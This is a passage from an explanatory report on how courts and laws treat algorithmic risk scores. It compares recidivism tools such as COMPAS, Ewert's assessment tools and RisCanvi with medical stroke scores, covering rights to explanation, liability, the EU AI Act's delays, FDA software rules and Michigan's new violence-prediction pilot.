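Loomis also objected that COMPAS took his sex into account. Because the software's method was secret, the two sides couldn't agree on how it did this. Loomis thought being male might raise the score, while the state said the software only compared him with other men. The court accepted either use, since a tool that ignored sex would misclassify both men and women. But Loomis had not brought a claim under the equal protection clause, the usual basis for challenging rules that treat the sexes differently, so the ruling doesn't settle whether such a claim would succeed.

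He also argued that a score based on groups deprived him of an individual sentence. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but not if it was one factor among several.

Under the ruling, a judge may not use COMPAS to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. The score also can't be the deciding factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge has to give other reasons that support the sentence on their own, and any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry five warnings:

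- The company has kept the weights secret.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately classes minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated it on people in Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- Its developers meant it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

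These limits are hard to apply. The court lets judges consider the score when deciding whether someone can be supervised safely in the community. If they decide not, the person goes to prison, so the score can still affect imprisonment. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule by writing that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. The court accepted the trial judge's statement that he would have given Loomis the same sentence without the score, although any judge could say this afterwards and nobody could test it.

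The warnings are also vague. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about race doesn't learn what to do with a score of 8. A more useful warning would say that nearly half of the probationers New York classed as high risk were not arrested again. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only courts in Wisconsin.

### Jeffrey Ewert and the missing research

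Canada's highest court put the burden on the prison service instead. Jeffrey Ewert, a prisoner who is Métis (one of Canada's Indigenous peoples), objected to five tools the service used to assess his risk. Matychuk's *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success* explains that the results can affect a prisoner's security level, parole hearings and escorted absences.

The service had known about the problem for years. According to the Yellowhead Institute, it admitted there were concerns about using the tools on Indigenous prisoners and said it would seek an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 the service closed his complaint and promised a review. Two courts relied on that promise when dismissing his case in 2007. When he sued again, it emerged that the service had never completed the research.

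Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that the service had breached this duty because it had good reason to doubt the tools' scores for Indigenous prisoners and kept using the tools without checking them. Ewert did not have to prove that the scores were wrong.

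Canada's rule is better than Wisconsin's because it puts the responsibility on the prison service, which has the records and can commission a validation study. Neither Wisconsin nor Canada had tested its tools on the people in question, but Wisconsin's court responded by warning judges, who have no means of running such a study. Ewert gained little personally, though. The Canadian court rejected his constitutional claims and declared that the service had broken the law, which did not change any decision about him.

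### Two credit scores in Europe

The strongest rights to an explanation come from European cases about credit. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that seriously affect a person. Where the law allows such a decision, the person can usually contest it and ask for a human to step in. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

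A company that only supplies scores could argue that it makes no decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, said that lenders made the decisions when a woman who had been refused a loan asked how it had scored her. It explained its methods in broad terms but kept the factors and weights secret. The lender couldn't explain the score either, because it didn't have the information.

The EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself a decision if the score plays a "determining role" in what happens next (CJEU, 2023). In the German case, banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low.

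By the same test, a score that automatically bars a prisoner from a parole hearing, as in Louisiana, would count as a decision. Virginia's sentencing score probably wouldn't, because judges diverted fewer than half of the people it recommended for diversion. A court would need figures like these on how often officials follow a score, since officials nearly always describe a score as advice.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) then settled what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The credit agency told her it had weighted certain facts about her equally, but the score it showed her suggested her credit was good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to a fuller explanation, and she was still trying to get it when the case reached the CJEU.

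The court held that the agency must explain the procedure it actually used, in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Sending her a complex formula is not enough, and neither is describing every step of the calculation. It may be enough to tell her how different facts about her would have changed the result. This kind of explanation, called counterfactual, helps a person contest a decision. People also have a separate right to see their own data, which lets them check it for errors.

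A company can no longer withhold an explanation just by saying that it would reveal a trade secret. It must show the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. A country can't have a rule, as Austria did, that trade secrets always override the right to an explanation. In Loomis's case, nobody outside the company, including the judges, saw the weights.

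### Why a prisoner has weaker rights than a phone customer

Directive 2016/680, not the GDPR, applies when police, prosecutors or prisons handle personal data to prevent crime or carry out sentences. EU governments wanted special rules for criminal justice because full access to files could warn suspects or endanger witnesses, and because they wanted to be able to adapt the rules to their own legal systems.

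The directive also restricts fully automated decisions, and national laws that allow such decisions must provide at least a right to human intervention. But its right of access does not include "meaningful information about the logic involved", and countries can limit access further. The directive mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but does not create rights. A prisoner in Catalonia who wants to understand his RisCanvi result therefore has a weaker claim under data protection law than the woman who was refused a phone contract. The reasons for secrecy hardly apply to him, since telling him how much weight the score gives to his education would not put a witness in danger.

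Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, partly fills the gap. It covers people who face a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including those that assess the risk of reoffending. If the decision seriously affects them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it to explain "the role of the AI system in the decision-making procedure" and the main elements of the decision. The right also applies when the score is only one part of the basis for a decision, such as when a prison board weighs it with other evidence.

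It is unclear whether anyone can use this right yet. The amended *Article 113*, which sets the Act's dates, does not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, but it does postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. A prison service could therefore argue that the right does not cover any system until December 2027.

### What does a doctor have to tell a patient?

Article 86 does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device. Patients depend mainly on informed consent, which requires a doctor to tell a competent adult the relevant facts and get their agreement before treating them.

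Under Britain's leading case, *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a doctor must take reasonable care to tell a patient about any material risk of a treatment and about reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant, or if the doctor should realise that this patient would.

For the 72-year-old woman with a CHADS2 score of 4, this means the doctor must tell her how high her stroke risk is, how far an anticoagulant would lower it, and that the drug makes bleeding more likely. The doctor doesn't have to explain how researchers chose the score's points. It is less clear whether she should be told that another model with the same accuracy might put her risk much lower. If knowing this would change her mind about the drug, she has a good argument that it is material.

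Consent protects patients less when a doctor offers no treatment because of a low score. In *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors need only discuss the alternatives they consider reasonable, if a responsible body of medical opinion would agree. A man who scores 0 may therefore never hear that an anticoagulant was an option. He can still ask for his medical records and point out that they leave out his high blood pressure.

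### One wrong score in each field

Suppose two mistakes happen in the United States. In one, a clerk enters another man's arrest on a prisoner's record, the prisoner's recidivism score rises, and a parole board refuses to release him. In the other, a hospital's software drops the diagnosis of high blood pressure from the record of a 66-year-old man with atrial fibrillation. His CHA2DS2-VASc score falls from 2 to 1, his doctor doesn't prescribe an anticoagulant, and he has a stroke.

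| | Wrong recidivism score | Wrong stroke score |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Hard to sue, but the agency can cancel its contract | The patient can sue a company that sold faulty software, and a regulator can act if the software is a medical device |
| Agency or hospital | Can correct the record, but is often immune from claims for money | The patient can sue |
| Judge, board member or doctor | Immune from claims for money; a higher court can overturn a judge's sentence | The patient can sue a careless doctor, and a licensing board can suspend the doctor |

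The prisoner can ask for a correction and a new hearing. If the board refuses, the federal courts offer little help. In *Swarthout v. Cooke* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that even where state law gives prisoners a protected interest in parole, the Constitution requires only a chance to be heard and a statement of reasons. Judges cannot be sued for damages over their rulings, and federal appeals courts generally extend this immunity to parole board members. The usual justification is that officials who feared lawsuits would decide timidly, but immunity also means that the prisoner who lost a year of freedom gets no compensation.

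Victims' claims against developers have also failed. In New Jersey, a man released before trial under a system that used the Public Safety Assessment was accused of murdering Christian Rodgers a few days later. Rodgers's mother sued the foundation that developed the tool for supplying a defective product. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court rejected the claim because the assessment was neither a physical object nor sold commercially, and so was not a "product" under the state's law.

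The patient can sue several parties, and a court can divide the blame among them. The doctor may be able to show that any competent colleague would have trusted the record. The software company may blame the way the hospital installed its program. This can make a lawsuit slow and expensive, but the defendants can't all avoid liability by blaming each other if one of them was careless.

The patient can also prove more easily than a prisoner that the error caused his harm. Civil courts require a chance of more than 50% that he would have avoided the harm without the error. Anticoagulants prevent about two thirds of the strokes that atrial fibrillation causes, so the drug would probably have prevented his stroke. A prisoner would have to show that the board would probably have released him with the right score, which is difficult when the board refuses most applicants.

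A new EU directive on product liability widens the difference. Countries must apply it to products sold after 9 December 2026, and it expressly treats software as a product. It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. A patient injured by faulty software can claim under it, but it does not list time wrongly spent in prison as a form of damage.

### Banned, high-risk or outside the law

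The AI Act is meant to prevent errors before anyone has to sue. It bans systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The European Commission's *AI Act* dates this ban to February 2025. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime. Tools that assess the risk of reoffending are legal if they do not rely on profiling alone, but they count as high-risk.

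Developers of high-risk systems must document how the system works, manage its risks, show that it is accurate and design it so that people can oversee it. They must also record where their training data came from, which a company could hardly do for the stroke dataset on Kaggle. Public bodies that use such systems must assess the effects on people's rights.

These duties were to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as law enforcement and the administration of justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

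Even then, systems already on the market will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A prison service could therefore keep using an existing tool for nearly four more years before the duties apply. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who calls the exemption "a loophole" and expects companies to rush risky systems to market. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues instead that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay only postponed the problem.

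Software that informs a diagnosis or treatment usually needs approval from an outside body under the EU's medical device law. If the software uses AI, needing that approval also makes it high-risk under the AI Act. A program like ECG2Stroke would face both sets of rules. The Omnibus allows the European Commission to limit overlapping duties where device law already gives equal protection. The text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the Commission to specify how by 2 August 2027.

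The Omnibus also lets organisations that use AI, not only developers, process sensitive data such as ethnicity when strictly necessary to detect bias. This removes an obstacle for a hospital that wants to check whether a score is calibrated for each group, but the hospital has no duty to do so.

The Act may not apply to some scores, because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. It probably doesn't cover CHADS2, and it may not cover the three RisCanvi predictions that add up points chosen by experts. It would clearly cover the boosted trees that Dribia recommended as a replacement. A prison service could therefore avoid the Act's duties by keeping the less accurate method, even though a bad points table can harm a prisoner just as much.

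### American rules for stroke software

The United States has no general law like the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and a 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. Exempt software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from medical information, give recommendations to a health professional, and let that professional independently review the basis for them rather than rely mainly on the software.

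The last condition favours readable models, because a doctor can check every point of a CHA2DS2-VASc score but nobody can review a neural network's reading of an electrocardiogram that way. ECG2Stroke would not meet the conditions anyway because it analyses a signal, so a company that wanted to sell it would have to deal with the FDA.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA interpreted the exemption narrowly and treated software that gives a risk score for a specific disease as a device. In January 2026, it replaced that guidance with a more lenient version. The agency now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Guidance is not binding, so the agency can change this policy without a new law.

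A separate US health department rule, issued under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, requires hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision tools use race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The duty took effect in May 2025. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity. The ruling left in place the duty to check tools for the other traits.

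The rule covers paper scores as well as software, so a hospital that uses CHA2DS2-VASc must consider whether the point it adds for women could lead to discrimination. The rule doesn't forbid the point, and a hospital could defend it as a way of correcting women's undertreatment. American courts have no equivalent federal duty to examine the recidivism scores they use.

### What the audit in Catalonia could and couldn't do

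RisCanvi had been in use for about 15 years when Dribia published its audit in 2024. By examining the running code, the auditors found that one screening threshold differed from the documented one. If a prisoner's total fell between the two, a lawyer who correctly applied the published rule would have got a different result from the software's.

An outside audit could not have found this. The Eticas Foundation, which examines algorithms in the public interest, published an audit of RisCanvi in the same year without access to the software. Interviews with prisoners and staff can show whether people understand or trust a score, but not whether the program follows its manual.

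Dribia's audit made it possible to hold the prison service to account for the system as a whole. Anyone can now see how many reoffenders the "high" level misses and ask the justice department to defend its choice of threshold. The audit is less help to an individual prisoner because it doesn't identify whose results were wrong. He would still need his own record and a body with the power to change the decision. Departments could partly fix this by rescoring past cases whenever an audit finds a mistake in the code and telling the people whose level would have been different.

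### Thirty per cent better at predicting violence

Michigan's prison department has announced a new tool for predicting violence without first auditing it. The department will pilot the tool at selected men's prisons from 1 December 2026, according to the announcement reproduced in Mathews (2026), *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*. The department developed the tool with Recidiviz, a nonprofit that works with criminal justice agencies in 19 states. The tool will use current data, whereas the existing system relies on information collected at set times.

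The tool will help place prisoners at one of four security levels. Level I prisoners have the most freedom of movement and prepare for release, while staff watch Level V prisoners closely and restrict their movement most (FOX 2, *Michigan prisons using AI to determine inmate potential for violence*, 2026). Prisoners at lower levels may also have more access to job training and higher education, so a wrong score could affect a prisoner's prospects long after release.

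The department expects the tool to improve its predictions of violence by "approximately 30%", but the announcement gives no basis for this figure. bzh.life's *У в'язницях США штучний інтелект прогнозуватиме, наскільки небезпечними можуть бути ув'язнені*, a Ukrainian report that draws on the technology site Futurism, also found no explanation of how the department calculated it. It was unclear whether the tool would make decisions or only advise staff. Dir.bg's *Затворите в САЩ поверяват оценката на затворниците на AI*, a Bulgarian report, says the department had been asked for comment.

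The figure could mean very different things. Suppose the existing system has an AUC of 0.60:

- If the AUC itself rises by 30%, it reaches 0.78, which would be better than most recidivism instruments.
- If only the part above guessing rises by 30%, from 0.10 to 0.13, the AUC is 0.63, and staff might not notice the difference.
- If the tool identifies 30% more of the prisoners who become violent, say 52 in every 100 instead of 40, the improvement could come entirely from a lower threshold that also flags more harmless men.

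The department says it will use the pilot to test the tool before considering wider use, which is more caution than many agencies have shown. But the results will be difficult to interpret because staff watch prisoners at Level V more closely, which may prevent some assaults and also lead to more reports of minor ones. To separate the tool's effect from the effects of closer supervision, the department would need to compare similar prisoners classified with and without the new score, preferably assigned at random.

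The law offers little help to a prisoner who disputes his new security level. In *Sandin v. Conner* (1995), the US Supreme Court held that prison conditions trigger due process protections only if they impose an "atypical and significant hardship", and an ordinary change of security level rarely does. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin similarly noted that the protections at sentencing may not apply to many routine prison decisions. Michigan would therefore not have to provide even the five warnings that resulted from Loomis's case. The department could still choose to publish a table like Montana's, showing how many prisoners with each score went on to assault someone, so that anyone could check the 30% figure.
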